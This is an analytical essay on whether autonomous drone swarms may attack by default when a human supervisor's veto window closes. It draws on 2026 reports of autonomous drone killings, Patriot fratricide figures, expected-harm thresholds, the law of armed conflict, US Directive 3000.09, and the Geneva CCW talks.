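The ten-drone attack in Ukraine had no supervisor. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that New Scientist reported the attack on 10 June 2026. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the attack was a test that took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without anyone approving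 the final choice of target.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that nobody could see video from the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed". People chose the area and the launch time but could not stop an attack after that. They later sent piloted drones to check the results and concluded that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

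This evidence is thin because it rests on one man who works in the industry, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine officially forbids fully autonomous final targeting of people. The later flights could show what the drones had hit, but probably not what the software had identified or whether anyone had tried to surrender. Tom's Hardware also reports one academic's inference that the attack must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily better. That inference goes too far, because Ukraine's own ban, or caution, could equally explain why the test was not repeated.

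There is more physical evidence for the Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the original New York Times investigation, published on 24 August. Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage of the drone and similar ones. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the roughly six drones in the group had transmitted by radio. The computers held terrain images for navigation, and code that the specialists said showed which kinds of target the drones could recognise.

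An operator is believed to have set a petrol station as the destination and left the software to pick out the propane tanks there. The drone did not reach the tanks, and The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded close to the station. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

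The evidence comes largely from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war, and the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. But the officials let reporters photograph the Nvidia modules in two of the drones. The lack of an antenna is also easier to check than a developer's memory of a test.

On this account, the deaths resulted partly from a navigation failure and partly from a human decision to attack a petrol station in a city. A supervisor with a video link might have seen people sheltering nearby and turned the drone away. But a veto protects bystanders only if the person holding it has orders to spare them and is willing to do so. This supervisor would have worked for the force that chose the petrol station, and might have let the attack continue.

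The drone's designers had made a veto impossible by leaving out the control link, which has the military advantage of giving defenders no signal to jam. A person could still have chosen the fuel tanks from earlier pictures before launch, because a fuel depot or petrol station does not move. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country is running its own tests in occupied Crimea of drones that select targets independently. By late August nobody had reported any deaths from them.

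## When firing by default is the better choice

Even with a working link, a supervisor cannot affect an attack if the veto window closes before they reach a judgement, because the weapon then follows its default.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists eight ways a decision to attack can turn out, depending on whether the target is really protected, as a school would be, and whether the operator and the machine each think so. The weapon attacks only if both think the target is unprotected, so either can prevent a mistake. But in all eight cases the operator has reached a view, and with a short veto window, time may run out before that happens. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) also raises the question of when a person with very little time to veto an attack is actually able to do so.

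Suppose a supervisor with five minutes per target judges 95 targets out of 100. The default applies to the other five. If the same supervisor has ten seconds per target and judges only 30, the default applies to 70.

### The rule

Three quantities determine which default does less harm when the veto window closes without an answer. Let *q* be the probability that the target nominated by the software is valid. Let *V* be the loss from not engaging a valid target, such as the deaths if a missile gets through. Let *H* be the harm from engaging an invalid one, such as an airliner.

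A weapon that fires does harm when the target is invalid, so its average harm over many such cases is (1 − *q*)*H*. A weapon that holds fire causes a loss when the target is valid, which averages *qV*. Firing is better only if

*qV > (1 − q)H*, or equivalently *q > H ÷ (H + V)*

The threshold differs widely between two illustrative cases, with harm in arbitrary units. In the first, a missile seems to be heading for a crowded warship. *V* is 1,000 and a mistaken shot would do harm of 50, so the threshold is 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 0.05. In the second, a drone has found what may be a military supply truck. Missing a real one would do harm of 10, but hitting a civilian vehicle would do harm of 500, so the threshold is 500 ÷ 510, or about 0.98.

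Suppose the software is 95 per cent accurate in both cases. For the warship, firing by default causes average harm of 2.5 and holding causes 950. For the truck, firing by default causes average harm of 25 and holding causes 9.5. The same software should therefore fire by default for the warship and hold for the truck.

"Accurate" here means that 95 of every 100 nominated targets are valid. A manufacturer may instead mean that the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of everything it examines, which can be very different if most of those things are harmless. The 2003 war in Iraq involved nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition sorties. A system that recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would have nominated nine missiles and 41 friendly aircraft. Its *q* would have been 0.18, even though it classified 99.9 per cent of the sorties correctly.

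The default also applies only to targets the supervisor has not managed to judge, which are probably the confusing ones. Suppose 95 of 100 nominated targets are valid, and the supervisor judges the 80 clearest, of which 79 are valid. Only 16 of the remaining 20 are valid, so *q* for the targets left to the default is 0.8 instead of 0.95.

### Buying time

A defence system sometimes has other options besides firing and holding. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied software that had to act when people might not answer in time. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each researcher in an office a software assistant whose tasks included deciding whether its user would be on time for a meeting. In an early approach, the assistant either waited for its user or decided alone, and this failed badly. Scerri and his colleagues replaced it with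 planned sequences of steps that could include a delay, such as postponing the meeting. The delay inconvenienced other people but gave the user longer to reply.

A drone can also gain time by circling. If the extra time would let the supervisor judge the target correctly, it is worth up to the average loss under the better default. For the truck, that loss is 9.5, so waiting is worthwhile if the fuel, the risk to the drone and the chance of losing the truck add up to less than 9.5. For the warship, the loss is only 2.5, and waiting would add more than that if it raised the chance of a real missile getting through by even one in 300.

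### Patriot's error rate

Hawley counted two fratricides in 11 Patriot engagements. If the other nine targets were valid, *q* is 9 ÷ 11, or about 0.82. Firing breaks even when *H* ÷ *V* equals *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), which here is 4.5. On these figures, firing was the better default only if wrongly shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

The Defense Science Board's figures give the same total. Hawley described all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, but this is imprecise because Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Nine of the ten engagements of ballistic missile tracks were valid, which gives a break-even ratio of nine. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was a mistake.

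*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), drawing on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, counts three friendly targets in 12 uses, which lowers the break-even ratio to three. The third was probably an aircraft that Patriot targeted but did not shoot down. Boese mentions such a case in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, and the Defense Science Board describes a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. It is reasonable to count a target that Patriot picked but did not hit, because *q* concerns nominations.

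The sample is so small that a single disputed incident can change the result this much. Even if the 11 engagements were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of mistakes would run from about 2 to 52 per cent, and the break-even ratio could be anything from 0.9 to 43. But they were not independent, because they took place in one short war with the same unreliable identification equipment. A person also seems to have approved the shot at the Tornado, so the count mixes automatic fire with human decisions.

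Counting engagements also leaves out false targets that nobody fired at. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described screens showing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in another exercise in April 2002. If crews in Iraq had rejected ten false targets, *q* for all nominations would have been 9 ÷ 21, or 0.43. Firing by default would then have been better only if a wrongful kill was less than about three-quarters as bad as a missed missile.

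Sources disagree about whether Patriot should have engaged the missiles it let through. US Central Command told Boese that crews had held fire on six because of where they were going to land. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *patriot hype patriot reality* (2003), found 23 Iraqi launches in an Army report, subtracted nine interceptions, one missile that blew itself up and four out of range, and concluded that Patriot should have intercepted the other nine. That conflicts with the Defense Science Board's later finding that no missile threatening a defended area went unengaged. The dispute matters for judging how well Patriot protected people but does not affect *q*, which measures only how often a nominated target is valid.

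### What changes the three quantities

The target's signature, the pattern by which sensors recognise it, affects *q* most directly. Few harmless objects fly like a mortar bomb, but many civilian vehicles look like military trucks. A trajectory towards the defended place raises both *q* and *V*. A missile that will land in an empty field may be a valid target, but *V* is close to zero because letting it land does almost no harm.

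Nearby civilians raise *H*, and they often lower *q* because the software can mistake their vehicles and aircraft for targets.

*V* should include only the loss from not firing now, so it is lower when the commander may get another chance to attack. If the commander has an 80 per cent chance of finding the supply truck again, *V* falls from 10 to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.996. A second layer of defence also lowers *V*. If a ship's close-in gun would stop 70 per cent of the missiles that the outer layer lets through, *V* for the outer layer falls from 1,000 to 300, and its threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.14.

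The table applies this reasoning to typical cases. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Nominated target | Chance that it is valid (*q*) | Loss from holding fire (*V*) | Harm from a mistake (*H*) | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, low missile closing on a ship in open water | High | Very high | Low if no friendly ships or aircraft are near | Fire |
| Mortar bomb falling towards a crowded base | High | High | Low if the airspace is clear | Fire |
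| Rocket heading for open ground | High | Almost none | Low | Hold |
| Unidentified aircraft near a working civil airport | Low | High if it is hostile | Very high | Usually hold |
| Slow drone approaching a city | Varies with other air traffic | Depends on what it will hit | Depends on what is below and nearby | Varies |
| Rocket launcher about to fire from open country | Fairly high if the software can recognise the preparations | High | Low | Fire |
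| Parked truck beside houses | Uncertain | Low, with other chances to attack | High | Hold |

### When defensive fire hurts bystanders

Firing at a valid target over a populated area can harm people on the ground, which the rule so far does not take into account. MEED's *One killed and one injured in drone attacks on the UAE* (2026) put the war's death toll in the United Arab Emirates at 12 by 1 April and attributed most of the deaths to falling debris. The latest victim was a man on a farm, killed by pieces of a drone that air defences had intercepted. ABC News' *Saudi Arabia says debris from an intercepted Houthi drone killed 1* (2026) reported that another interception killed someone in Saudi Arabia in September. These deaths do not show that the defenders should have held fire, because nobody knows how many people the drones would have killed if they had not been intercepted.

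If *D* is the harm from firing at a valid target, the benefit of firing falls from *V* to *V* − *D*, and the threshold becomes

*q > H ÷ (H + V − D)*

With *V* at 100 and *H* at 50, the threshold is 0.33 without debris and 0.56 if debris does harm of 60. If the debris would do as much harm as the drone, firing is not worthwhile even when the target is certainly valid.

An explosion that injured 32 people in Bahrain on 9 March 2026 may have been such a case. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American Patriot interceptor had flown low over the neighbourhood. They thought it had most likely malfunctioned, but also considered that it might have intercepted a real drone at low altitude or been fired at a false radar signal. Landay, Pell and Hartman (2026) report in *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain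 blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* that Bahrain's government told them the missile had hit an Iranian drone and saved lives. The government offered no evidence that a drone was there.

If there was a drone, Lewis and colleagues considered the shot irresponsible, because an interceptor exploding that low endangers civilians as much as the drone does. The older type of Patriot missile carries an 84 kg warhead, compared with 50 kg on Iran's Shahed-136 drone. A defender could therefore set the system to fire by default over the sea and hold fire over houses, unless the drone was heading for a target where a hit would be much more dangerous.

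### Airliners

Mistakes near airports can be the deadliest. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people. Iran had just fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and expected retaliation. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) found that the operator had probably failed to align the missile unit correctly. A 105-degree error would have made the airliner seem to come from the direction of Iraq instead of the airport.

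Suppose a real cruise missile would have killed 20 people. Counting only lives, firing was justified only if the probability that the target was a missile exceeded 176 ÷ 196, or 0.90. The operator could not have been close to that sure without ruling out an airliner, since four other airliners had taken off just before Flight 752. Closing the airspace would have removed most of the danger to passengers and made any remaining aircraft more likely to be hostile. The Canadian team criticised Iran for leaving it open.

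The unit's orders required it to hold fire by default. Mumford (2020), in *UIA flight 752*, quotes an Iranian report that operators who could not reach their command centre had no authority to fire. This operator got no reply and fired anyway. The Canadian team distrusted much of Iran's account but knew of nothing that contradicted this part. A rule to hold fire is therefore weaker if it exists only in orders than if the weapon cannot fire without a signal from the command centre. However, such a lock would also stop a unit that had lost contact from defending itself.

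Firing at a correctly chosen target can also bring down an airliner. In December 2024, an Azerbaijani airliner crashed after Russian missiles exploded near it, killing 38 people. Vladimir Putin said the missiles had been aimed at a Ukrainian drone (Associated Press, *Putin says Russian air defenses were to blame for Azerbaijani jet's crash*, 2025). If so, the deaths belong under *D*, and better identification of the drone would not have prevented them.

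### Urgent attacks

Firing by default can also be the better choice in an attack. Suppose a drone's software is 80 per cent sure that it has found a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. Holding back would do harm of 200 if the software is right, and attacking would do harm of 100 if it is wrong. The threshold for attacking is therefore 100 ÷ 300, or 33 per cent. Since 80 per cent is above that, the drone should attack if its supervisor does not answer in time.

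Now suppose the launcher is parked for the night, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that it will fire or escape before a person can look at it. *V* falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 0.91, so the drone should hold, even though the software and the launcher are the same.

Buildings seldom justify that kind of urgency, because they cannot move. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American strikes on Iran, a direct hit struck a girls' school. Landay and colleagues report that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, possibly because their targeting data was out of date. Nothing in their account suggests that a weapon fired by default. But the strike shows how a target that was valid when chosen can become invalid before the attack, and how much harm the mistake can do. Unless an enemy is about to use the building for something deadly, waiting to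 check the target again does little harm by comparison.

### Putting lives on one scale

Many people would refuse to value a sailor, a schoolgirl and a truck on the same scale. Some think it is worse to kill a bystander than to fail to save a soldier. Others think no expected benefit can justify letting a machine kill someone nobody has identified. The law also requires attackers to take precautions to verify their targets, regardless of the average harm.

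The rule can accommodate some of these views. If a mistaken killing counts as ten times worse than a death the weapon failed to prevent, *H* in the warship example rises from 50 to 500. The threshold becomes 0.33, and the 95 per cent accurate system should still fire. No number can express an absolute ban on such killings, and anyone who accepts such a ban should reject firing by default wherever the weapon might hit a person by mistake.

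Anyone who allows firing by default is at least implicitly weighing the harm of a mistaken shot against the harm of a missed target. When *q* is 0.95, firing does less harm on average only if a mistaken shot is less than 19 times as bad as a missed target. When *q* is 0.99, it must be less than 99 times as bad. A commander may have other reasons for the choice, but others can use this calculation to judge whether the ratio is defensible.

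The result also depends on who sets the values. The attacking force bears much of the loss when a valid target escapes, while the people harmed by a mistake are often foreign civilians with no say in the decision. If the force counts their deaths at a hundredth of the proper value, *H* for the supply truck falls from 500 to 5, and the threshold drops from 0.98 to 0.33. An attack that should be ruled out would then seem justified.

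### When nobody knows how accurate the system is

Software that performs well on a test range may do much worse in a town where it wasn't tested, and an enemy can use decoys to worsen its performance. Douer and Meyer (2018) faced a similar problem in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which presents a mathematical model of how much a human operator contributes to what an automated weapon does. The model needs known and stable probabilities, which real operations may not provide. In that case, they advise caution with the results but argue that varying the inputs can still reveal useful patterns.

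In the warship example, firing is better whether *q* is 0.2 or 0.99, so the navy needs only good reason to think that *q* is above 0.05. In the truck example, the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 changes the answer, so a rough estimate is not enough.

A tester would need about 150 correct nominations in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that *q* is above 0.98. Those tests would have to include the kinds of vehicle, civilian traffic and deception that the drones will meet in use. A force entering new territory is unlikely to have such results, and until it does, a drone that finds the truck should hold fire if nobody answers.

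## How law, policy and proposed rules separate defence from attack

Even if firing by default would do less harm on average, a commander still has to obey the law of armed conflict. Much of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Firing a gun at an incoming mortar bomb and flying a drone into a truck are therefore both attacks under the treaty, which has no lighter rules for defenders.

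Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that, as far as feasible, avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

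The treaty requires only "all reasonable precautions" in fighting at sea or in the air that does not endanger civilians on land. The Red Cross's commentary describes this standard as slightly less demanding than doing everything feasible. It covers a Phalanx gun firing over open water but not a C-RAM gun in Baghdad. Because the standard depends on where the fighting takes place, it would apply equally to a swarm attacking warships far from land.

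The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Israel has not joined, though both accept a general duty to take feasible precautions.

The same duty can require very different things of a gun crew and a drone commander because it depends on what is feasible. When a mortar bomb is four seconds from a base, the crew can already identify it by its path and can learn little more by waiting. If a drone can circle a parked truck for five minutes, its commander may find out that the truck belongs to a farmer.

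Article 57 does not require a veto or a person's approval for every shot. A force can verify a target before launch, such as a fuel depot that it photographed the same morning. But if a swarm finds its own targets after launch, someone has to check them during the flight, or the force has to rely on the software's identification.

### Can a commander plead a lack of time?

Suppose a swarm destroys a civilian lorry, and the swarm's commander explains that the supervisor had only ten seconds to check the target, a limit the commander had set. Article 57 does not directly address this situation, and lawyers could argue either side.

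The commander's defence would start with the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the word means what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Speed is a military consideration because a longer countdown might have let other targets escape. The commander could also point to artillery. Nobody can call back a shell, but firing one is lawful if somebody has verified the target.

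The Dutch government took a similar view of autonomous weapons, holding that human control is sufficient if commanders exercise it when planning the attack. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) calls this the "wider loop" approach.

The argument against the commander is that Article 57 also binds people at the planning stage and covers their choice of methods. The duty therefore already applied when the commander set the countdown, under no time pressure. If five minutes was feasible, choosing ten seconds was a failure to take a feasible precaution. The commander cannot use the lack of time during the countdown as an excuse, because otherwise a force could reduce its legal duties by building faster weapons.

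The comparison with artillery also works less well for a swarm that searches for targets, because a gunner fires at a place that someone has already checked. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control at the planning stage may be enough for targets that commanders can map beforehand, but not for targets that turn up during a mission, because civilians may arrive after the launch.

The argument against the commander is stronger for the parked truck, but it would not make every short window unlawful. A commander who allowed a ten-second window only for attacks on rocket launchers about to fire could show that a longer one would have given them time to launch their rockets. The commander has to justify the limit by the reason for choosing it, and cannot rely on the supervisor's lack of time.

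Responsibility may also differ between the people involved. The supervisor did not choose the ten seconds, so may have a good legal defence even if the commander has none. A commander whose drones came with a fixed countdown can blame the designer for the setting, but could still have refused to use them near houses. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that when many people each play a small part in an attack, a court may find that none of them had the intent or knowledge needed for a war crime conviction. They want human control strong enough to prevent that.

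### The American exemption for defence

Unlike the treaty, American policy treats defence separately. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for developing and using weapons with autonomous functions. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive, first issued in 2012, neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon must either go through a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

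Weapons such as Phalanx qualify for an exemption that covers the defence of crewed installations and platforms. It has four main conditions.

The weapon must have a human supervisor, which the directive defines as an operator who can intervene and end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage, including when it malfunctions. A drone with no control link could not meet this condition, but a swarm with a reliable link could if the veto window were long enough. The definition sets no minimum time, though a supervisor with ten seconds to judge five targets would probably be unable to intervene in time.

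The weapon may select only materiel, meaning equipment, as its target. The 2012 version excluded "selecting humans as targets". A swarm that targets soldiers does not meet this condition, but one that targets trucks could meet it even if the trucks have drivers.

The system must be used for local defence, either of an installation or, from on board, of a platform such as a ship. A swarm searching the countryside for trucks does not meet this condition because it is defending neither.

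Finally, the weapon must be intercepting an attempted attack that is time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defence. A strike on a parked truck fails this condition because the truck is not attacking anyone. A strike on a rocket launcher preparing to fire on a town comes closest, but the rockets have not been launched and the drone is not providing local defence, so only a very generous reading of the exemption would cover the strike.

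An attacking swarm therefore fails two of the four requirements, local defence and an incoming attack, even if it meets the other two. But a swarm of interceptor drones protecting an American base could meet all four, because the exemption depends on the task, not the type of aircraft. The 2023 version added another exemption, for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel. It could cover some of an attacking swarm's defensive functions, but it would not cover the attack itself.

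A swarm that does not qualify for the exemption can still be legal and permitted. Senior officials review such weapons before development and again before fielding, and they can approve them. Amoroso and Tamburrini also note that high-ranking officials can override the policy. The defensive exemption spares some weapons an extra review, but it does not imply that attacking with similar weapons is wrong.

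A swarm whose operator selects every target, as in Auterion's Maryland demonstration, counts as semi-autonomous and can avoid the review. If an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, the directive forbids it to select any target that an operator has not already chosen.

The January 2023 version of the directive is the latest confirmed one, but it may no longer be in force as of December 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the president told the secretary of defense in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

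The order worried some members of Congress. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a hurried rewrite could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Congress was also considering putting some of these rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that a defence bill would codify some testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons but did not spell out what human judgement would involve. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning. That could bring choices made before a swarm takes off under the same policy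 as the weapon itself.

### What the Red Cross, campaigners and scholars would allow

The ICRC does not divide weapons into defensive and offensive. In 2021 it called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The rules would allow other autonomous weapons, but limit what they target, where and for how long they operate, and whether they can be used where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

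Phalanx firing at missiles over open water fits these limits fairly easily. A swarm attacking unoccupied radars in a desert might fit them too, even though its use is offensive. The limits would ban the same swarm from attacking soldiers, however long its veto window was.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepted Phalanx and Iron Dome because of their surroundings, their targets and the human override. None of these reasons depends directly on how little time the operator has to intervene. If the campaign is right about these systems, a short veto window is not enough to make a drone swarm acceptable.

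Britain's Ministry of Defence avoided much of the question by defining autonomy narrowly. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that its doctrine called a weapon autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent, and automated if it followed preset rules. Under that definition, Phalanx is automated. A swarm that recognises trucks and attacks them unaided would not be autonomous either, because it does not understand what its commander intends. The definition therefore cannot separate defence from attack, and a House of Lords committee found it inconsistent with other countries' usage.

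More recent British policy focuses on the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication requires "appropriate human oversight". That wording could justify different veto windows for intercepting a missile and attacking a truck, but someone still has to decide what is appropriate for each.

British forces have also rejected an attacking weapon because it gave people too little control. An early version of Brimstone, an air-launched missile, searched for its own targets inside an area a person had marked out. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force asked for a modified missile that a person could guide to a target with a laser.

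Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish most sharply between defence and attack. They want people to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, to remain answerable for crimes, and to make the decisions that affect human lives. They would require a person to pick every weapon's target, or choose it from a list of suggestions, unless states agreed on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow a weapon to fire by default, subject to a human veto, only if it has an exclusively defensive function and its targets are equipment. Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS gun could qualify when used against incoming shells and missiles. Patriot could not qualify when it fires by default at crewed aircraft, because they count occupied vehicles as human targets.

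For attack, the least control they would accept is a person approving each target the software proposes. They would allow this for targets that people chose during planning, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. They would also allow it against people or occupied vehicles in places such as deserts and the high seas, if no civilians are present. A person can then check whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

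The proposed rules would generally require more control over weapons that loiter, learn or work as a swarm, because these are harder to predict. An attacking swarm may do all three, so its operator would normally have to choose the targets. A longer veto window would not meet this requirement, because the swarm would still attack if the supervisor did not respond.

The table shows, for four cases, whether each of these rules would let a weapon fire unless a person vetoes it. The entries for the directive refer to the 2023 version.

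| Target | US directive | ICRC | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a crewed ship | Yes, without the extra senior review | Yes, within limits | Yes, if states agree on the exception |
| Unoccupied enemy radar in a desert | Only if senior officials approve the weapon | Possibly, within limits | No |
| Military truck with a driver, beside houses | Only if senior officials approve the weapon | Probably not | No |
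| Soldiers in open country | Only if senior officials approve the weapon | No | No |

The ICRC and Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree most clearly about the radar. No civilians are nearby and nobody would die, so the usual reasons for caution are weak. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer a restrictive starting rule because new weapons may have unforeseen dangers, and they worry that the ICRC's approach would leave states too much discretion. But their rule could forbid some low-risk attacks until states agree to allow them, which may take years.

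### A five-second minimum

In two 2026 papers, ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. ARI would exclude systems that engage incoming munitions, where physics limits the time available. Examples are C-RAM and the active protection systems that take milliseconds to destroy a rocket fired at a tank. The five-second default would cover lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships, when the situation is not time-critical.

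This is close to the distinction between imposed and chosen limits, but the exclusion could leave crewed aircraft unprotected if it depends on the computer's classification. In 2003, Patriot's computer classified the RAF Tornado as an incoming missile, so under such an exclusion the five-second rule would not have protected the aircraft. Congress could avoid this by requiring a delay whenever a system might mistake a crewed aircraft for a munition, but that would also slow the response to real missiles.

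ARI bases the five-second figure mainly on research into how quickly drivers understand a traffic situation when they take over from an automated car. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness. Their awareness keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the range in which ARI thinks judgement is possible.

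Its main source is a 2017 laboratory study by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter. Thirty-four people watched animated traffic scenes of 1 to 20 seconds, then reconstructed the cars' positions and speeds. Their accuracy on position levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

These results are stronger evidence against very short windows than for a window of five seconds. The participants were watching an ordinary road and knew that questions would follow. A drone supervisor may look up after hours of quiet at an unfamiliar aerial view. The supervisor then has to judge whether the target is lawful, which is harder than remembering where it was. If five seconds is too short to understand traffic fully, it is unlikely to be enough to make that judgement.

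ARI also cites research on combat identification as evidence for an upper limit on useful waiting. Delays of about ten seconds in updating the positions of forces made identification significantly worse. But old information is a different problem from having longer to think. A supervisor who watches live video for a minute has current information throughout, so the research gives little reason to keep that supervisor's window below ten seconds.

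The objection that five seconds is too short is strong, because an operator may need four of them to read an alert and reach the button. That would leave one second to judge the target, or all the targets if several alerts arrive together. A useful rule would have to give each target its own time. ARI accepts that five seconds would not by itself have prevented the Tornado accident, and describes the number as a minimum that commanders can extend.

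The five-second legal minimum would also allow the ten-second countdown for the parked truck, and a designer could cite the law as proof that ten seconds was long enough. Congress could guard against this by requiring commanders to justify any window shorter than the situation allows, even if it exceeds the minimum.

Military planners are more likely to object that the delay could let an enemy without such a rule strike first. ARI acknowledges that a minimum delay could put American forces at a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian machines. It replies that slow data links already delay American systems, and that even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

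A five-second delay would make little difference to most attacks on ground targets. If 5 per cent of the remaining targets escape in every ten seconds of waiting, as in the earlier example, the delay would let two or three targets out of 100 escape. A drone flying at 20 metres per second could avoid the delay by reporting its target 100 metres earlier. In a close fight between two swarms, however, waiting five seconds could mean losing many drones.

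For such cases, ARI would let operational commanders waive the rule when the mission requires it, if they notify Congress. It compares this to the notice Congress already receives about cyber operations and covert action. Commanders would probably want waivers for jammed areas, and Congress would at least learn how often they use them. But unless waivers expire, an emergency measure could become routine, as Patriot's automatic mode did.

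The proposal also has to specify what a drone does if its operator has not answered after five seconds. ARI intends the rule to make semi-autonomous operation the norm, with a person authorising targets. A minimum delay alone does not achieve that, because a drone could wait five seconds and then attack an unapproved target. If the law also required approval, the delay could instead stop an operator from approving a target by reflex.

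### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed international rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A 2025 draft by its expert group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording could allow less human involvement against an incoming missile than against a truck, but it sets no minimum time for either.

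The group adopted its report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says the two countries gradually made the text much weaker. Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the later negotiations relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

The report was one step towards the convention's Review Conference in Geneva that November. The convention has 128 member states, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but that majority was not enough under the convention's consensus rule.

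Løvold recounts that most states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters agreed to weaker and weaker versions, and the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". In the early hours of 21 November, Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and the conference removed both.

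The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding. They therefore left open how much control people should have over defensive weapons and whether an attacking swarm may fire by default.

Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that exceptions for systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome would make a treaty easier for military powers to accept. Such exceptions might reassure a government that fears losing its missile defences, but they would not have resolved the final dispute in November, when Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

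Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines set a precedent by negotiating their treaty that way. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid a Russian or American veto, but it would bind only the states that joined.

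## Whether the defensive precedent carries over to attack

The talks in Geneva left open whether an attacking swarm may fire by default, so armed forces that want such a weapon still have to justify it. Written out in steps, the precedent argument is:

1. Armed forces use defensive weapons that fire unless a supervisor vetoes the engagement within seconds.
2. That use is acceptable.
3. A swarm that attacks unless a supervisor vetoes the engagement within seconds is like those weapons in every respect that makes their use acceptable.
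4. If two uses are alike in every respect that makes one of them acceptable, the other is acceptable too.
5. Therefore it is acceptable for a swarm to attack unless a supervisor vetoes the engagement within seconds.

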